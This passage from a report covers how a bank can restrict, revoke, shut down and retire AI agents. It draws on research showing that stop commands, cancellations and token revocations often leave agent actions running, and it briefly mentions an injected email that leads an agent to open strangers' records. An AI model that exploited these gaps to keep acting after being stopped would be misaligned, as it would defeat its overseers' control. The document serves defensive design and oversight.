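OpenAI and Knight both had warning signals well before the worst harm, but failed to judge them correctly and tell the right people. Whether detection was the weakest control in these cases depends partly on whether it includes that judgment and reporting, which buying more monitoring software does not improve. Meta's support tool better supports the usual argument that detection is the weakest control, because the misuse continued for six weeks without any publicly known warning, and Meta acted once it knew.

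Hindsight makes early signals look clearer than they were. Knight's staff ignored 97 emails of a type they ignored every day, presumably because most such emails had never mattered. OpenAI's on-call staff were judging one alert among many. Most warnings that firms acted on in time also never became well-known cases. Even so, staff at both firms eventually knew something was wrong and kept the system running while they investigated. A rule to pause first and investigate afterwards would have helped both, though it would also have caused some unnecessary pauses.

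The right design also depends on how fast the harm grows. At OpenAI, two weeks passed between the June alert and the break-in, which was plenty of time to phone the right person. At Knight, only an automatic limit could have acted quickly enough to prevent a large loss. The complaints agent could cause harm slowly or quickly, depending on whether the bank caps its daily refunds.

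## Restriction, revocation, shutdown and retirement

Suppose the head of complaints learns of the 400 wrong refunds and orders the agent shut off. The engineer could remove the agent's refund tool, cancel its credentials, end the program or delete the agent from the bank's directory. Each action stops something different, and some take effect much later than the engineer might expect.

### Four ways to stop an agent

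Restriction removes some of an agent's permissions or tools while the agent keeps running. Revocation invalidates a credential before it expires. Shutdown ends the agent's running processes and its ability to cause further effects. Retirement permanently removes the agent's identity, its permissions and the jobs that depend on it.

| Act | At the invented bank | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The bank removes the refund tool | The agent still reads emails, opens customer records and writes to tickets |
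| Revocation | The bank cancels the agent's refresh token | The program still runs, and access tokens it already holds may still work |
| Shutdown | The bank ends the agent and its statement reader, and makes sure that neither can cause anything further | The identity and permissions, so staff can restart the agent |
| Retirement | The bank deletes the identity, permissions and scheduled jobs | The logs and refund records, which the bank still needs |

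OpenAI advises firms to prepare for both revocation and shutdown, because ending a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. If the bank revokes the tokens while the statement reader is halfway through a customer's statements, the reader can still finish its summary from the text it already has. If the bank only ends the program, the tokens stay valid, and a scheduler may start the program again a minute later.

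### What a kill switch covers

A kill switch may perform any of these four acts, and it is hard to tell which from the name. Podala Narasimha proposes one that, in a single rehearsed action, revokes the agent's identity, stops all its running copies, cuts it off from the network and ends its sessions at the gateway, a checkpoint that handles all its requests. The much narrower "disable" control in Microsoft's Entra prevents an agent from signing in and receiving tokens but keeps its identity in the directory, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*. A vendor could call either one a kill switch, or use the term for a button that only turns off an agent's refund tool.

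Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the agent's identity is enough, even if the program keeps running, as long as every request must pass through a checkpoint the bank controls. The complaints agent would meet that condition only if the customer database and the payments system refused requests that bypassed the checkpoint. If an engineer had given the agent a static key for the database to get round a fault, blocking the agent at the checkpoint would leave that route open.

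A bank that buys a kill switch should find out which credentials it cancels, which processes it ends and how long each action takes. A timed drill would show this, and OpenAI recommends holding drills before giving agents broad autonomy.

### How revocation works

The complaints agent has several ways into the bank's systems, so the bank has to close them in a sensible order:

1. **Disable the identity at the central login service.** The agent can no longer sign in. If the bank skipped this step and revoked only the refresh token, the agent could sign in with its own key and get new tokens.
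2. **Revoke the refresh tokens.** The agent can no longer exchange them for new access tokens.
3. **End its sessions.** The ticketing system may keep the agent signed in for hours without asking for a token again.
4. **Tell the connected systems.** The login service sends a security signal to the mail server, the database and the payments system, so that they refuse tokens they would otherwise accept.

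Static API keys fall outside this procedure. The bank has to cancel each one at the service that issued it.

For the second step, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for revoking tokens. It is designed mainly for software that gives up its own tokens, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. The software has to identify itself, and the server refuses to revoke a token that belongs to different software. A security team can hardly rely on a misbehaving agent to give up its tokens, so the team needs administrative control of the login service.

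Under the standard, the server returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, so an engineer who pastes in the wrong string during an incident would still see "success". It is better to check whether the database refuses the agent's next request.

### Why an access token can outlive its revocation

Lodderstedt and colleagues require servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommend it for access tokens. Access tokens are difficult to revoke because of how the receiving system checks them.

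In one design, the token refers to a record at the authorization server. Each time the agent presents the token, the database queries the authorization server to check what the token permits. Once the bank revokes the token, the agent's next request fails.

In the other design, the token itself contains the agent's name, its scope, an expiry time and a digital signature that only the authorization server can produce. The database checks the signature and expiry time without contacting another system. This is fast, but revoking the token doesn't change its contents. The signature is still genuine and the expiry time is still in the future, so the database lets the agent in.

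*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, acknowledges that such tokens cannot always be revoked everywhere immediately. It describes revoking all of a user's access tokens as extremely complicated, and perhaps technically impossible, when the user has many of them across many systems.

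At the invented bank, suppose the complaints agent receives a 60-minute access token for the customer database at 10:05. It then starts opening records it has no reason to see, at 30 a minute. At 10:22 the bank disables the agent's identity and revokes its refresh token. The agent cannot get another access token, but the one it holds works until 11:05 unless the database checks back with the authorization server or receives a signal. That leaves 43 minutes:

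43 minutes × 30 reads a minute = 1,290 reads

The login service would show the agent as disabled from 10:22. An investigator who took that as the end of the incident could leave out more than a thousand later record reads when working out which customers to notify.

### What a five-minute token changes

With a five-minute token, the agent would have renewed its access at 10:10, 10:15 and 10:20. The last token would expire at 10:25, three minutes after the revocation, so the agent could read 90 more records instead of 1,290. At worst, if the agent renewed its token just before the revocation, it could read 150 records after the revocation, compared with 1,800 with a 60-minute token.

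The table compares this with two other remedies, for one agent and one database:

| Design | Records read after 10:22 | Requests to the authorization server per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked locally | 1,290 | 1 |
| 5-minute token, checked locally | 90 | 12 |
| 60-minute token, with a check back at every read | Almost none | About 1,800 |
| 60-minute token, with a revocation signal that takes a minute to arrive | 30 | 1 |

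Renewing each token twelve times an hour adds very little load. Even 500 agents that each held tokens for four systems would make only 24,000 requests an hour, or about seven a second.

The larger drawback is that the agents depend more heavily on the authorization server. If that server fails for ten minutes, every five-minute token expires and all 500 agents stop. With 60-minute tokens and evenly spread renewals, only about a sixth of the tokens would expire in that time. Checking tokens with the server at every read is more fragile still, because as soon as the server failed, the database would have to either refuse every request or accept tokens it could not check.

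Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend a general limit of one hour for access tokens and suggest considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Five minutes is short, but IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft standard for tokens that accompany a request from one internal service to the next, gives it as an example. The invented bank could reasonably use five-minute tokens for customer records and refunds, and longer ones for systems where an extra hour of access would do little harm.

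A limit on the number of operations may suit agents better than a limit on time. South recommends this because agents work so fast. The complaints agent made 30 reads a minute, so a credential limited to 100 reads would have stopped it in under four minutes, even if nobody had noticed. However, the database would have to count reads as well as check the credential's signature and expiry time.

The bank can also take the more drastic step of withdrawing the cryptographic key that signed the token. Systems that no longer trust the key reject everything signed with it. If the bank uses the same key for all its staff, this would also lock out everyone else who holds a token. Withdrawing the key is therefore a poor way to stop one agent, though it is the right response if the key itself has been stolen.

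### Security signals in practice

Signals offer the best combination in the table, but only for systems that act on them. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, builds on an OpenID Foundation framework for sharing security events. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that Entra and the services that receive tokens exchange these events directly, in near real time. An earlier proposal, for a list of revoked tokens that services could check periodically, expired without becoming a standard.

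Microsoft began with its email, chat and document services, which subscribe to critical events at the login service. If an administrator disables an employee's account, the email service, Exchange, can reject the employee's access token before it expires and require a new sign-in.

Coverage for agents is narrower. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* lists three events that trigger revocation for non-human accounts: disabling the account, deleting it, or finding that it is at high risk. The feature applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the common interface to Microsoft's office data, and excludes "managed identities", which are accounts that Microsoft's cloud manages for programs.

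If the complaints agent reads its mailbox through Graph, it might therefore lose access to the mailbox almost immediately, at 10:22, but keep reading the bank's own customer database until 11:05. Staff who saw the emails stop could easily assume the agent had stopped too.

Even the covered systems need testing. The undated michev.info post *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes deleting a non-human account and still making Graph requests with its token almost a day later, contrary to Microsoft's documentation. The author initially suspected a licensing restriction. This was one practitioner's test, and Microsoft may have changed the service since. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on instant revocation for accounts of this type. A bank can check its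 own set-up in an afternoon by disabling a test agent and timing its last successful request.

Sub-agents make revocation harder. If the complaints agent creates a narrower version of its token offline and passes it to the statement reader, the authorization server may have no record of the new token. South finds no clear, immediate way to send a revocation down such a chain of agents. This is another reason for a bank to prefer token exchange through the central server.

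### When a restriction is better than a full stop

A sudden stop can do harm of its own. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework from staff in Barclays' model risk team who were writing in their own name, give the example of a trading agent that has made one trade and was about to make a second to offset its risk. If the bank ends the agent between the two, it is left exposed to price changes. *MI9* proposes four milder levels of response:

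1. The agent keeps working under closer monitoring, and a person reviews its high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot plan new ones until someone has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions of them.
4. The agent moves to an isolated environment, where its tools return realistic responses but have no real effect.

Wang and colleagues reserve termination for critical violations that these levels fail to contain. Their evidence for the approach is limited. They tested the whole framework on 1,033 scenarios written by a language model, where it blocked 58% of attempted violations as they happened. They did not measure whether gradual restriction causes less damage than an immediate stop. The trading example is persuasive on its own, but most agents in a bank do not hold half-finished trades.

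The complaints agent's owner would have more ordinary options:

| Restriction | What it does | When it beats a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent can look things up but cannot pay refunds or change tickets | Its actions are wrong but its reading is harmless and useful to staff |
| Removing one tool | The agent loses refunds and keeps the rest of its work | Staff know which tool is causing the harm |
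| Lower spending cap | The agent can pay, for example, 10 refunds a day instead of 100 | Staff suspect an error but have not confirmed it |
| Network quarantine | The program stays in memory but cannot reach other systems | Investigators need to examine it as it was during an attack |

Removing the refund tool is the best of these options for the 400 wrong refunds. Customers still get prompt replies, and Dana issues the refunds until the bank corrects the fault. A cap of 10 refunds a day would limit the loss to £500 a day, which may be acceptable for an afternoon while someone checks the fee records.

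Read-only mode would be a bad response to the email with hidden instructions because the agent could still open strangers' records, and that access is part of the harm. Quarantine is better because it stops the reading at once and preserves evidence that a shutdown might destroy. The agent would also stop serving customers, so Dana's team would have to take over the mailbox.

OpenAI advises firms to revoke the narrowest authority that is causing the problem, which preserves useful work. This is sensible when staff understand the problem, but otherwise a narrow restriction may close only one of several routes, as OpenAI's quick repair of its server did in July. If the bank cannot explain why the complaints agent is misbehaving, it should stop the agent first and restore its tools one at a time.

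Software can apply some restrictions automatically. Podala Narasimha describes a "circuit breaker" that stops an agent's attempts after repeated failures or refusals and hands the problem to a person. For the complaints agent, three refused ticket updates in a row might trigger it. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to small steps the firm has approved in advance and leave serious or unclear cases to people.

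Restrictions should also be easy to loosen. In Valente and Zalewski's design, a restriction can become weaker or stronger as evidence arrives. An employee can lift some restrictions by passing an identity check, while others stay until the security team has investigated. An identity check reveals little about an agent that has the right credentials but misapplies the refund policy, so a person would normally have to review its work.

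Restrictions can be delayed in the same way as revocation. If the access token lists "issue refunds" among its permissions, removing that permission at 10:22 does not change a token issued at 10:05. The payments system may keep accepting refunds until the token expires at 11:05. To make the restriction immediate, the bank has to enforce it in the payments system.

### Borrowed identities and shared credentials

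If the complaints agent uses Dana's login, the bank cannot disable the agent's access without disabling hers. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, proposes a single request that would cancel all of a user's tokens and require the user to sign in again. This would help if a criminal had stolen Dana's tokens. But if the agent has her password, it can sign in again, perhaps before she does.

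To cut off an agent that uses Dana's login, the bank would have to change her password, end all her sessions and make sure that nobody gives the agent the new password. In the meantime she cannot answer complaints, even though the bank needs her to take over that work from the agent. A manager who knows this may hesitate to order the agent cut off.

A token that names both Dana and the complaints agent solves most of the problem, because a payments system that reads both names can refuse any request that lists the agent as the actor and still accept Dana's own requests.

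Agents that share credentials pose a similar problem. If ten agents use the same API key and one is faulty, cancelling the key stops all ten. The bank could first give the other nine a new key, but the faulty agent would keep working while staff did so. Giving each agent its own key takes some extra administration, but lets the bank cancel one agent's access without stopping the others.

Agents with separate identities can still share credentials. According to Microsoft, several agents in Entra can come from one "blueprint", a template that holds their credentials and obtains their tokens. An administrator can disable one agent's identity without stopping the others. But if someone steals the blueprint's credential, the bank has to replace it, which could interrupt every agent made from that blueprint.

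Entra also lets a firm block new tokens for a broad category of identities. Before enforcing such a rule, Microsoft recommends running it in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. A bank that first tried the rule during an emergency might stop its fraud detection agent along with the complaints agent.

### Retirement

A disabled agent still exists. South warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which leaves a dormant way in. If the bank moves complaints to a new product, it should retire the old agent completely:

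- **Identity:** delete the agent's entry and keys at the central login service.
- **Permissions:** remove the agent from the access lists of the mailbox, customer database, ticketing system and payments system.
- **Scheduled jobs:** delete any job that starts the agent, including jobs that run under another account.
- **Vendor connections:** cancel keys that the vendor holds, and close any route through which its systems can call the bank's.
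- **Property:** transfer or delete files, mailboxes and other resources that belong to the agent.

SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across many systems, could automate part of this by passing each deletion in the central directory on to every connected system. South describes the work to extend SCIM to agents as experimental. Booth and colleagues list it as a possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities, but they also ask the public how firms should manage and revoke agents' keys, so NIST had not settled that question by February 2026.

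Deleting too much is also a risk. Microsoft says that deleting a blueprint in Entra also deletes all the agent identities created from it, along with their user accounts, and that nobody can reverse the deletion after 30 days. If the statement reader and the complaints agent came from the same blueprint, deleting it could leave the mortgage department without a tool it uses every day.

It is safer to disable an agent first, see what breaks, and delete it later. Microsoft suggests disabling agents when retiring them gradually. The waiting period should be longer than the time between runs of the agent's least frequent job. For example, if an agent prepares a quarterly report on complaints, a month without problems does not show that nobody needs it.

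The bank should keep a retired agent's entry in its inventory, marked with the retirement date, so that an investigator can still look up an identifier found in a two-year-old payments log.

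## Whether a stop command ends the work

When an agent's control panel shows "stopped", it may only mean that the software accepted the order, while work the agent started earlier carries on elsewhere. If the head of complaints orders the complaints agent off at 10:22 and the panel shows "stopped" a minute later, she will probably assume that no more refunds or emails can go out, but some still may. Several papers published since July 2026 test or model this difference between the reported status and the work still running.

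### What an operator expects

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, divides the usual expectation into four parts:

- While the agent waits for a person's approval, none of the actions under control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the agent resumes, it does not repeat an action it has already completed.
- Once the software reports a run as cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

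All four depend on when an action counts as done. Khan places this at the commit point, the moment after which the tool that performed the action can no longer withdraw it. An email reaches its commit point when the agent's mail tool hands it over for delivery, and a card payment does when the payment tool sends the request that captures the money. A stop can prevent an action only before its commit point. Afterwards, the bank has to remedy the effects, for example by asking the customer to return the money.

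An agent can therefore keep computing after a stop without breaking the fourth expectation. For example, the statement reader might finish a summary after the stop, but the summary has no effect outside the program if no system will accept it.

Software makers do not formally promise all of this. Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead people to expect it, and leaves each framework's maintainers to decide whether a gap is a fault or a design choice.

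### Tests on six frameworks

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the agent's steps and supplies controls such as approval pauses, cancellation and time limits. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six open-source frameworks. Each test was a small scripted workflow that wrote to a log at the commit point. The tests used no AI model, so the results did not depend on a model's behavior. Khan defined in advance what would count as a failure.

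| Framework | Parallel action can complete during an approval pause | Repeats an earlier action on resuming | Cancelled work can still take effect | Timed-out work can still take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
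| CrewAI | No approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before it reports the timeout |

Five of the frameworks have approval gates, which pause the agent before an action. In all five, a parallel action could complete during the pause. For example, the complaints agent might ask Dana to approve a £120 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. The framework holds the refund but sends the email. Dana then rejects the refund, but the customer already has an email promising it. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it had no gate to test.

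The second problem is that resuming after a pause can repeat a payment. According to its documentation, LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning when it resumes. If that step paid a £30 refund before asking for approval of something else, it could pay the refund again, and the customer would get £60.

A "yes" for cancellation means that at least one kind of tool kept running. In the Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread could finish its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. In three of these frameworks, Khan also tested tools that the framework could interrupt, and those stopped cleanly. An operator who presses the stop button usually cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

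The differences between frameworks suggest that developers can avoid some of these failures. For instance, OpenAI's framework does not allow its built-in time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt.

Developers can also reduce the approval problem by changing the order of the steps. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions set to run in parallel with the approval request, in the same step, went ahead during the pause. All 363 actions that came after the approval in the same sequence waited for the decision. A bank could therefore have the agent write to the customer only after Dana has decided, though the reply would be slightly slower.

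### What happened with real models

The scripted tests show that a parallel action can slip through, but not how often a model would ask for one. Khan therefore connected four models to LangGraph and gave each of them 300 runs on three tasks that had tended to produce the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18%:

| Model | Runs in which an action took effect during the pause |
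|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model asked for a risky action together with another one, the risky action went ahead during the pause. Khan's test program placed the approval pause beside the risky action instead of in front of it, and the scripted tests had already shown that this arrangement fails, so this part of the result adds little. The 18% mainly measures how often these models combine actions on tasks chosen to encourage it. All four models are well behind the leading models of December 2026, which may combine actions more or less often.

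The gap stayed mostly hidden on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, other researchers' benchmark of customer service work for shops and airlines. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time. The live test had measured requests that combined a consequential action with a harmless lookup, but none of the models' 71 requests with a consequential action on τ-bench also included a lookup. GPT-4o did request two or more consequential actions at once in 9 of its 52 requests that included any.

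Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend more on the task than on the model's caution. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two separate consequential steps, such as publishing something and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Refunding a customer and then writing to her is the same kind of job, so the bank should not assume that the gap will stay latent in its complaints department.

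### Cancellation as a request

Other researchers have found similar problems with cancellation in different software. *Nexus* (2026), a paper about a system for running agents, describes a task with twelve stages, each of which took a fifth of a second and left a record. The experimenters cancelled the task after the third stage. It stopped there if it checked for cancellation before each stage; otherwise it completed all twelve, eight or nine of them after the system had answered the cancellation request. If each stage had been a refund, the bank would have paid eight or nine customers after receiving confirmation of the cancellation.

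Some standards explicitly allow work to continue after a stop command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing groups of agents, points out that a system receiving a cancellation under MCP "is not obligated to actually stop the work". This is a reasonable rule for a standard, because the receiving system may already have passed the commit point, but it means a bank should treat an acknowledgement only as a sign that its request arrived.

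In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) applied a 30-item checklist to a desktop agent program that Joshi had built. The program failed 14 items, including the one on making a stop command apply throughout the program. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such failures, but this is one person's assessment of one program.

None of these papers repeats Khan's tests, so they support the general finding about cancellation but don't confirm the results for each framework. Khan reports the same results in at least three computing environments, which helps rule out one machine's setup as the cause but is not an independent replication.

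Public discussions among the frameworks' developers provide some independent support. LangGraph's maintainers have an open issue about agents with several approval requests waiting at once, and have merged a partial fix. Khan reported a related fault, in which a crash at the wrong moment makes LangGraph repeat an action. Several other developers reproduced it, and three proposed code changes would fix it. Khan also found 13 reports by users of three projects: five about parallel approval requests, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None describes an action that went ahead while a person was still deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not have noticed them.

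### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair is a separate program, SoundGate, that stands between the agent's tools and the outside world. Before a tool performs an action, it submits the action to the gate and waits for a release. The gate follows four rules, one for each expectation:

1. It holds an action that needs approval until a person decides.
2. It refuses a rejected action, even if the agent submits it again.
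3. It releases each action only once.
4. After someone cancels a run, it refuses everything further from that run, however late it arrives.

The framework can still run steps in parallel or leave a cancelled tool running, but the tool cannot complete its action unless the gate releases it. With the gate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. In 20 τ-bench tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate actions and delayed each by about a thousandth of a second.

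Like the checkpoint that Podala Narasimha proposes, the gate works only if no path bypasses it. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool keeps acting as it did before, and the mistake may go unnoticed. Khan's stronger version uses the operating system to block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it runs, which is inconvenient but reveals the mistake.

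The bank's payments system is already in the right place for such a gate, provided that every refund passes through it. The bank could add the four rules there, alongside the £50 limit. For rule 3, it would need to give each refund a fixed reference, such as the complaint number and the fee, so that the system can detect repeated requests.

SoundGate does not control lookups, because it treats reading as harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a public web page but not for a customer's account history. Once the database returns a stranger's record to a stopped agent, no later step can undo the harm. A bank should therefore have its customer database refuse a stopped agent's reads as well.

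The gate cannot recall a payment it has already released or detect when a person's approval was unwise. If it breaks down, all the actions that depend on it stop. It had faults during development, including one that could have released the same action twice. Khan found and fixed them through unusually thorough testing, and a bank that writes its own version would need comparable tests.

### The job left in the queue

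Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, start from a case in which every ordinary sign of a stop is present and the work still goes ahead. At the invented bank, it would run like this:

1. The complaints agent puts a refund in the payment queue, and the payments system reserves the money.
2. The head of complaints orders a stop, and the agent's software acknowledges the cancellation.
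3. The login service revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process ends.
5. A separate payment program takes the refund from the queue and pays the customer.

The acknowledgement, the revocation and the end of the process are all real, but none of them affects the refund. The queue accepted it while the agent still had permission, and the payment program never checks the agent's token, so shorter token lifetimes would not help either.

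Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, found comparable behaviour in real software that companies use to pass messages between systems. In one test on Kafka, a request that Kafka had authorised earlier could still write its data after every server had applied a revocation. Another system, NATS, can report that it has no stored or pending messages while a job it has already handed out can still publish a result. An engineer who sees an empty queue may therefore conclude too early that the work is over.

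Santos-Grueiro's repair for Kafka blocks new uses of the revoked permission and waits for earlier requests to finish before reporting that the revocation is complete. It worked in a test installation, for one way of writing data. The delay is useful to a bank because it is better to wait ten seconds for the last refund to finish than to get an immediate report of success that is wrong.

### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot be determined

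Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for checking whether the authority behind an agent can still cause any action. The firm first retires that authority in a central record, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every system that could complete an action for the agent then blocks the retired authority and lists the work it accepted before the block. Finally, the firm matches each job sent from one system to another with an outcome at the receiving system. This step is necessary because two systems can both correctly show no waiting work while a job is in transit between them.

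The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- **Stopped:** every relevant system has its block, and every earlier action and job has a known outcome. Zhu and Wang call this "quiescent".
- **Not stopped:** there is evidence of something specific that is still live, such as a refund waiting in a queue.
- **Cannot be determined:** nobody has found live work, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

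Hearing nothing more does not justify changing the third verdict to the first. If a vendor's system can neither list its waiting jobs nor block them, the bank would see the same evidence whether or not a refund was still waiting. Another hour without activity does not help settle the question unless the vendor can show that its jobs expire.

Here, an agent can count as stopped even if some of its processes are still running. Stopping it does not undo refunds that the payments system accepted before the block.

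Zhu and Wang reject cutting off everything the agent ever started or used, because agents share tools. Suppose one copy of the statement reader serves both the complaints agent and the mortgage department. Shutting it down would also stop mortgage checks unrelated to the incident, but if the bank leaves it running, it may keep processing files that the complaints agent sent.

The proposed solution is to record which authority each job relies on. If a job loses that authority, it may continue only if another valid authority is enough to support it, and the system must formally move the job to that authority without widening what the job may do. For example, a mortgage check can continue on the mortgage department's authority, but a complaint file cannot continue just because the same program also does mortgage work. If a job needs the authority of both departments, losing either one ends it.

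Zhu and Wang discuss several other 2026 papers on parts of this problem. *VERA* removes one delegation from a chain of agents while preserving any permission that another valid route supports. *ResidualAuth* examines how much history a firm must keep to work out who is still authorised after a revocation. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* proposes credentials that lapse unless they are continually renewed, which limits the damage if the controlling system disappears. *AID-Guard* requires the firm to trace any request submitted before a revocation to its outcome, because the revocation may not have cancelled it.

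The evidence for Zhu and Wang's procedure is mostly theoretical. They prove that it never wrongly reports "stopped" under certain conditions, including a complete list of the systems involved. Their test suite has 17 cases and uses no real payment or cloud provider. A late action went through in both cases where the program only acknowledged a cancellation, and in the one case where the authority was retired without a block at the receiving system. With the block, the receiving system refused the action in both cases. These results confirm that the program follows the design, but a bank would still have to find out whether its own systems can supply the evidence the procedure needs.

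### What the bank should check

The bank should have an answer for each row of this table before it says the complaints agent has stopped. The rows apply Zhu and Wang's approach and Khan's findings to the invented bank.

| What to check | Evidence that settles it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | The payments system refuses the agent's refunds and lists all those it accepted before the block | An empty queue |
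| Customer records | The database refuses a test lookup under the agent's authority | A "success" message from the login service |
| Emails and ticket updates | The mail and ticketing systems refuse new items and account for unsent ones | An agent that has stopped replying |
| Running copies | Every copy of the agent and of its sub-agents has ended, including little-used ones like the copy that OpenAI found late | A control panel that shows one copy as stopped |
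| New starts | No mailbox rule, schedule or automatic retry can start the agent again | Ending the current process |
| Credentials | Staff have disabled the identity and cancelled static keys, and tokens passed to sub-agents no longer work | Revoking the agent's main token |
| Open approval requests | A late click by Dana on an old request releases nothing | Telling staff to ignore the requests |
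| Jobs sent between systems | Each job has an outcome in the system that received it | Separate reports that nothing is waiting |
| Vendors | The vendor supplies the same evidence for its own systems | An acknowledged cancellation |
| Shared tools | The statement reader continues only with mortgage work, on the mortgage department's authority | Leaving it running unchanged |

Staff should start with the blocks in the first three rows, because these prevent further harm even if staff have missed a copy of the agent or a key. The remaining steps can take hours.

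For refunds, the check is a matter of counting. Suppose the agent had sent 40 refunds to the queue by 10:22, and the payments system installed its block at 10:24. By 10:30 its records show 33 refunds accepted before the block and 6 refused after it. Four of the 33 went through after the order to stop, so they belong in the incident record. One refund has no outcome:

40 − 33 − 6 = 1

If staff find that refund in a queue of payments waiting to be retried, the verdict is "not stopped". If the queue belongs to a vendor that cannot say where the refund is, the verdict is "cannot be determined". Once the vendor shows that its system refused the refund, all 40 have an outcome and the bank can tick the first row. The bank still has to deal separately with any of the 33 that were wrong.

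The vendor row will probably be the hardest to complete. Khan left out closed, hosted agent services because outsiders cannot install test instruments in them, and most of the other experiments ran on small test systems that the researchers controlled. All of these studies are preprints from the second half of 2026, and none tested a bank's payments system. A bank that rents its complaints agent therefore cannot learn from published results what the vendor's stop button does. It can ask which rows the vendor can prove, then try the button during a drill with test refunds in the queue.

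## Who decides to stop an agent and what replaces it

If the complaints agent starts opening unrelated customers' records at 2:00 on a Sunday morning, the head of complaints will probably be asleep. The engineer on call can shut the agent off but may not know whether he is allowed to.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to decide before launch who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators have started asking how banks can shut down autonomous systems and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

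### Who knows what

The order to stop could come from the agent's business owner, the security team on call, the risk function or an automatic rule. Each works from different information:

| Who decides | Information available | What is missing | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | The refund policy, the customers and how much work staff can take over | Whether an attacker is involved | Service targets, if the agent stops |
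| Security team on call | Credentials, logs and signs of an attack | Whether a customer was owed £5 | Their reputation, if they cause an outage |
| Risk function | The bank's legal duties, its tolerance for losses and similar faults in other agents | The details of tonight's case | Little if customers wait, a lot if it approved an agent that does harm |
| Automatic rule | Only what it measures, such as refunds per day | Everything else | Nothing, so a named person has to answer for its mistakes |

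The Gulf News opinion article *AI’s kill switch* similarly says that technical teams may know how to disconnect a system, while business and risk teams know what an interruption could affect. The agent's owner and the risk function also have different incentives. The owner will probably stop the agent too late because her department has to get its work done. The risk function may be too cautious, especially about restarting the agent.

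For the complaints agent, the bank could divide the authority like this:

- **Restrict:** an automatic rule, the engineer on call or the owner, without asking anyone.
- **Stop:** the engineer or the owner, either of them alone.
- **Be told:** Dana's team, which takes over the emails; the risk function; compliance staff, who check for reporting deadlines; and any department that shares the statement reader. Nobody waits for their reply before stopping the agent.
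- **Restart:** the risk function, at the owner's request.

One person can therefore stop the agent, but restarting it takes two people. This makes sense because a mistaken stop costs the bank some overtime, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm.

If the bank rents the agent, the vendor may also be able to stop it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should do so. The bank needs its own way to block the agent, since it may notice a wrong refund long before the vendor does. The vendor should also be able to stop the agent, because it may see a fault at another bank before this bank notices it.

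### When stopping pays

Suppose that stopping an agent costs £20,000 in disruption, and that a real fault would cost £2 million if the agent kept running. If the alarm is false, the bank wastes the £20,000. Stopping pays when the expected loss from carrying on is greater than the cost of the stop:

chance of a real fault × £2,000,000 > £20,000

The bank should therefore stop the agent once the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of the stop divided by the loss that the stop would still prevent, which excludes money the bank has already lost.

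An expensive fallback process, meaning the manual or simpler procedure that takes over from the agent, raises the threshold. If the fallback brings the cost of a stop to £400,000, the bank should wait until the chance of a real fault exceeds 20%. One agent can also have different thresholds for different faults, as these invented figures show:

| Suspected fault | Cost of a stop | Loss prevented | Stop if the chance exceeds |
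|---|---|---|---|
| Large fault, cheap fallback | £20,000 | £2,000,000 | 1% |
| Large fault, expensive fallback | £400,000 | £2,000,000 | 20% |
| Complaints agent pays wrong refunds for a day | £1,000 | £5,000 | 20% |
| Complaints agent leaks customers' records | £1,000 | £500,000 | 0.2% |

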